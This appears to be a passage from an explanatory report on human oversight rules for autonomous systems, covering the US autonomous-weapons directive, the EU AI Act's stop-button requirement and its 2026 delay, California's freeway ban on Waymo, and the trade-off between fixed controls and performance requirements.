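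The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions call for human judgement over the use of force, but neither requires a person to approve each shot. Firlej and Taeihagh explain that US officials thought the phrase "human control" was too restrictive because it could suggest a weapon that needs constant human input, so they avoided it. A commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon.

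If a weapon can't complete an attack as its operators intended, the revised directive requires it to break off or get further instructions. The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions. If a weapon uses AI, the military must be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

The 2012 version had a rule for *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed vehicle and lost contact, it could not choose new targets, but it could still attack the ones it already had. This is a compromise between the quarry truck, which stops when it loses contact, and DARPA's underground robots, which carry on.

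Most fully autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. One exception is for weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided an operator supervises them and can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. For example, a missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches a ship 20 seconds after radar first detects it 6 kilometres away. An operator might be able to check one target in that time, but if ten missiles arrive together, there are only two seconds for each. The exception therefore relies on supervision when a supervisor can do least, although the operator can still switch the whole system off if it starts firing at a friendly aircraft.

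The directive makes the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons responsible for using them with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. It does not specify how to divide blame between a commander and a designer when the weapon does something neither expected.

### The "stop" button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

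Because the system must reach a "safe state", stopping it is not always enough. Suppose a hiring program has sent rejection letters to 200 of 500 applicants when a manager finds that it has been marking down everyone over 50. Pressing stop protects the other 300, but to reach anything like a safe state, the employer also has to withdraw the 200 letters and have somebody read those applications again. A provider could make this easier by designing the program to hold each batch of letters for a day before sending it.

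The Article allows a low-stakes tool to have simpler oversight measures than a dangerous one. It requires continuous watching only where oversight wouldn't be effective without it, and it has no rule about lost communication links. Employers and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The school's purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, in which case the law doesn't require a stop button for it.

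Article 14 does not apply yet either. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed on 8 July 2026, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the dates because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

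Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring program in 2029 that has no stop procedure, provided the same model was on sale in November 2027. The rule spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterward.

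The amendment also moved the Machinery Regulation from the first of the AI Act's two lists of product laws to the second. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the first list, but mostly not to those covered by the second, where the EU has to write equivalent requirements into each product's own law. Article 14 will therefore not apply directly to a warehouse cart whose AI detects people.

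The AI requirements that the Commission has to add to the Machinery Regulation must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. EUROGIP points out that a manufacturer should then need only one assessment for the whole machine, where it might have needed two. If the Commission copies the requirements faithfully, this won't make anyone less safe. Machines must already have emergency stops in most cases. Article 14 would add other requirements, such as guarding against over-reliance, which are more likely than the emergency stop to be lost when the rules are carried over.

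The amendment also narrows the high-risk category. AI counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes software meant solely for convenience or efficiency. A program that plans the shortest routes for a fleet of carts might fall outside the definition, even though a bad route can send a cart through a crowded doorway. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the EU may also limit Article 14 and neighbouring articles for products that stay on the first list, wherever the product's own law protects people equally well.

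Cars, aircraft and marine equipment were already on the second list, and the Act does not cover military systems, so Europe's best-known stop-button rule does not apply directly to most of the machines that could run someone over.

| Rule | Intervention that must be possible | By whom | Availability | If the link fails | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2021 law | Deactivate the car; approve manoeuvres | Technical supervisor | On call, without constant watching | Car goes to a minimal risk condition | Keeper, even without fault |
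| UK, 2024 Act | Take over after a warning, or respond to problems | User-in-charge, or licensed operator | No monitoring for immediate intervention | Left to regulations and authorisations | Insurer pays first; operator and manufacturer face sanctions |
| California, 2026 rules | Immobilise the car; controlled stop; leave an emergency zone | Remote drivers and assistants | Emergency calls answered in 30 seconds | Company must explain how the car reaches a safe state after a system failure | Manufacturer receives the notices |
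| Texas, 2026 rules | None specified beyond contact with emergency services | Fleet support specialist | Whenever the vehicle operates | No separate rule; car must reach a safe state if its driving system fails | Authorisation holder or owner receives citations |
| US drones, 2025 proposal | Simple commands in flight | Flight coordinator | Oversight of several aircraft possible | Drone follows a planned response | Company |
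| IMO drafts for ships | Intervene when necessary | Master, on board or ashore | Several ships only under conditions | Ship enters a fallback state | Master has responsibility for the ship |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Deactivate functions; end an engagement under supervision | Trained operators | Depends on the weapon | No new targets for semi-autonomous weapons (2012 version) | Those who authorise, direct or operate it |
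| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Override, reverse, stop in a safe state | People whom the user assigns | Enough for effective oversight | No rule | Provider for the design; user for assigning people |

None of these rules sets a maximum number of road vehicles per operator. California comes closest by setting a time limit for answering the phone.

### Stopping a whole fleet

A regulator can also intervene without controlling any vehicle directly. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the department called these operations an imminent hazard to public safety. It imposed the ban six days after three Waymo cars entered a construction zone and five days after another tried to overtake police.

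The order works rather like a very slow emergency stop. It overrides Waymo's own plans and stays in force until the company gives the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It doesn't need a radio link or an attentive operator. Since every car has much the same software, the order can also prevent a fault in cars that haven't shown it yet.

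A stop that takes five days is too slow to protect a person in front of a car, but it can prevent some of the later incidents when a fault recurs every few days across a fleet.

Waymo's freeway service had already gone through one such stop and restart. The company opened it to the public in November 2025, suspended it in May after cars drove into construction zones, recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software, and resumed in late July. The DMV said the new incursions happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures taken after incidents on 18 May. This is like resetting a factory's emergency stop after a repair that did not fix the fault. The obvious remedy is to require stronger evidence before a restart, for example by testing the cars in staged construction zones that the company has not seen.

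The DMV could hardly have made such a limited order a few years earlier. Under its 2018 rules, the only formal penalties were to suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars kept blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the department instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The 2026 rules let it limit how many cars a company runs, restrict them to certain roads, hours or weather, or require a person in the car. A regulator that can only stop a company's service entirely will hesitate to do so, much as Herrmann argues that workers hesitate when their only control is an off switch. Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, so the freeway order disrupted public travel far less than a suspended permit would have.

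Texas would have found this harder. If its DMV decides that a vehicle endangers the public, it has to send the company a notice and allow a reasonable time for repairs. If the company doesn't make them, it has ten days to request a review, and the department has another ten to decide, before any restriction begins. The department also reads the law as letting it regulate each vehicle, not the whole fleet, so a fault in shared software may require a notice that covers thousands of cars individually. It can, however, suspend an authorisation immediately if the company's paperwork is out of date.

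The Texan procedure does protect companies from a mistaken or political order, and California's has a fault too. The freeway ban had been in force for six days before the San Francisco Business Times made it public, and passengers who had been riding through construction zones had reason to want to know sooner.

### Fixed controls or measured performance

Most of these rules are either *fixed control requirements* or *performance requirements*. A fixed control requirement specifies the equipment or ability that must exist, such as a brake pedal, a stop button or a technical supervisor. A performance requirement specifies a result and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. The central rule of the British Act is a performance requirement that self-driving cars be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

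The best argument for fixed controls is that an inspector can check them before anyone gets hurt. It takes a minute to find out whether a car has a working stop button. Fixed controls also help in situations that nobody predicted, when a manufacturer's own evidence is least useful. If every vehicle has the same control in the same place, a firefighter only needs to learn it once.

Performance is much harder to check when the failures that matter are rare. Suppose human drivers are involved in one death for every 80 million miles, which is roughly the American rate. Let *r* be a driverless fleet's true rate of deaths per mile. The chance that it covers *n* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rn*). For a deathless record to rule out the human rate with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when *r* is 1 in 80 million. This gives

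*n* ≈ 3/*r* = 3 × 80 million = 240 million miles.

The California State Assembly puts Waymo's driving in the state from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025 at 61.5 million miles, about a quarter of the 240 million. A regulator can learn sooner from minor crashes, which are far more common, but a low rate of minor crashes doesn't prove that the cars rarely cause deaths. The software also changes every few months, so a company could drive 240 million miles without driving them all with the current version. An update can make the cars less safe, as did the one that caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

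Fixed requirements have a serious defect of their own, because a designer can meet them with something useless. A stop button satisfies a rule that requires one even if nobody is watching, and a technical supervisor satisfies a rule that requires one even if 300 cars request help at once. Fixed requirements also preserve old assumptions. A brake pedal made sense when every car had a driver facing the road, but keeping it in Zoox's cars would add cost and perhaps danger without benefiting the people inside.

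Performance rules, such as California's 30-second limit, avoid both problems when the result is easy to measure. The DMV doesn't have to decide whether a company meets the limit with more staff, better software or cars that need less help. The rule also discourages inattention, because a company that spends too little on operators will start to miss the limit.

NHTSA's approach is harder to defend because it is removing a fixed control before the performance requirements meant to replace it are ready. The cap of 2,500 cars limits the harm if this turns out badly, and NHTSA can still order recalls, but a recall comes after the fault has appeared on the road. It would be safer to let the number of cars without manual controls grow only as the tests become available.

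Regulators can require specific abilities for some purposes and measured results for others. It makes sense to require the few abilities that people will need when all the predictions have failed, which are stopping the machine, moving it afterwards and reaching somebody who knows its situation. These need little attention on an ordinary day. Measured results are better for response speed and the share of construction zones that a car recognises, because performance matters more there than the equipment used to achieve it.

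Someone needs to test whether companies comply with either kind of rule. An inspector could call a company's emergency line at three in the morning, time how long the agent takes to answer, and ask the agent to immobilise a particular car parked outside the inspector's office.
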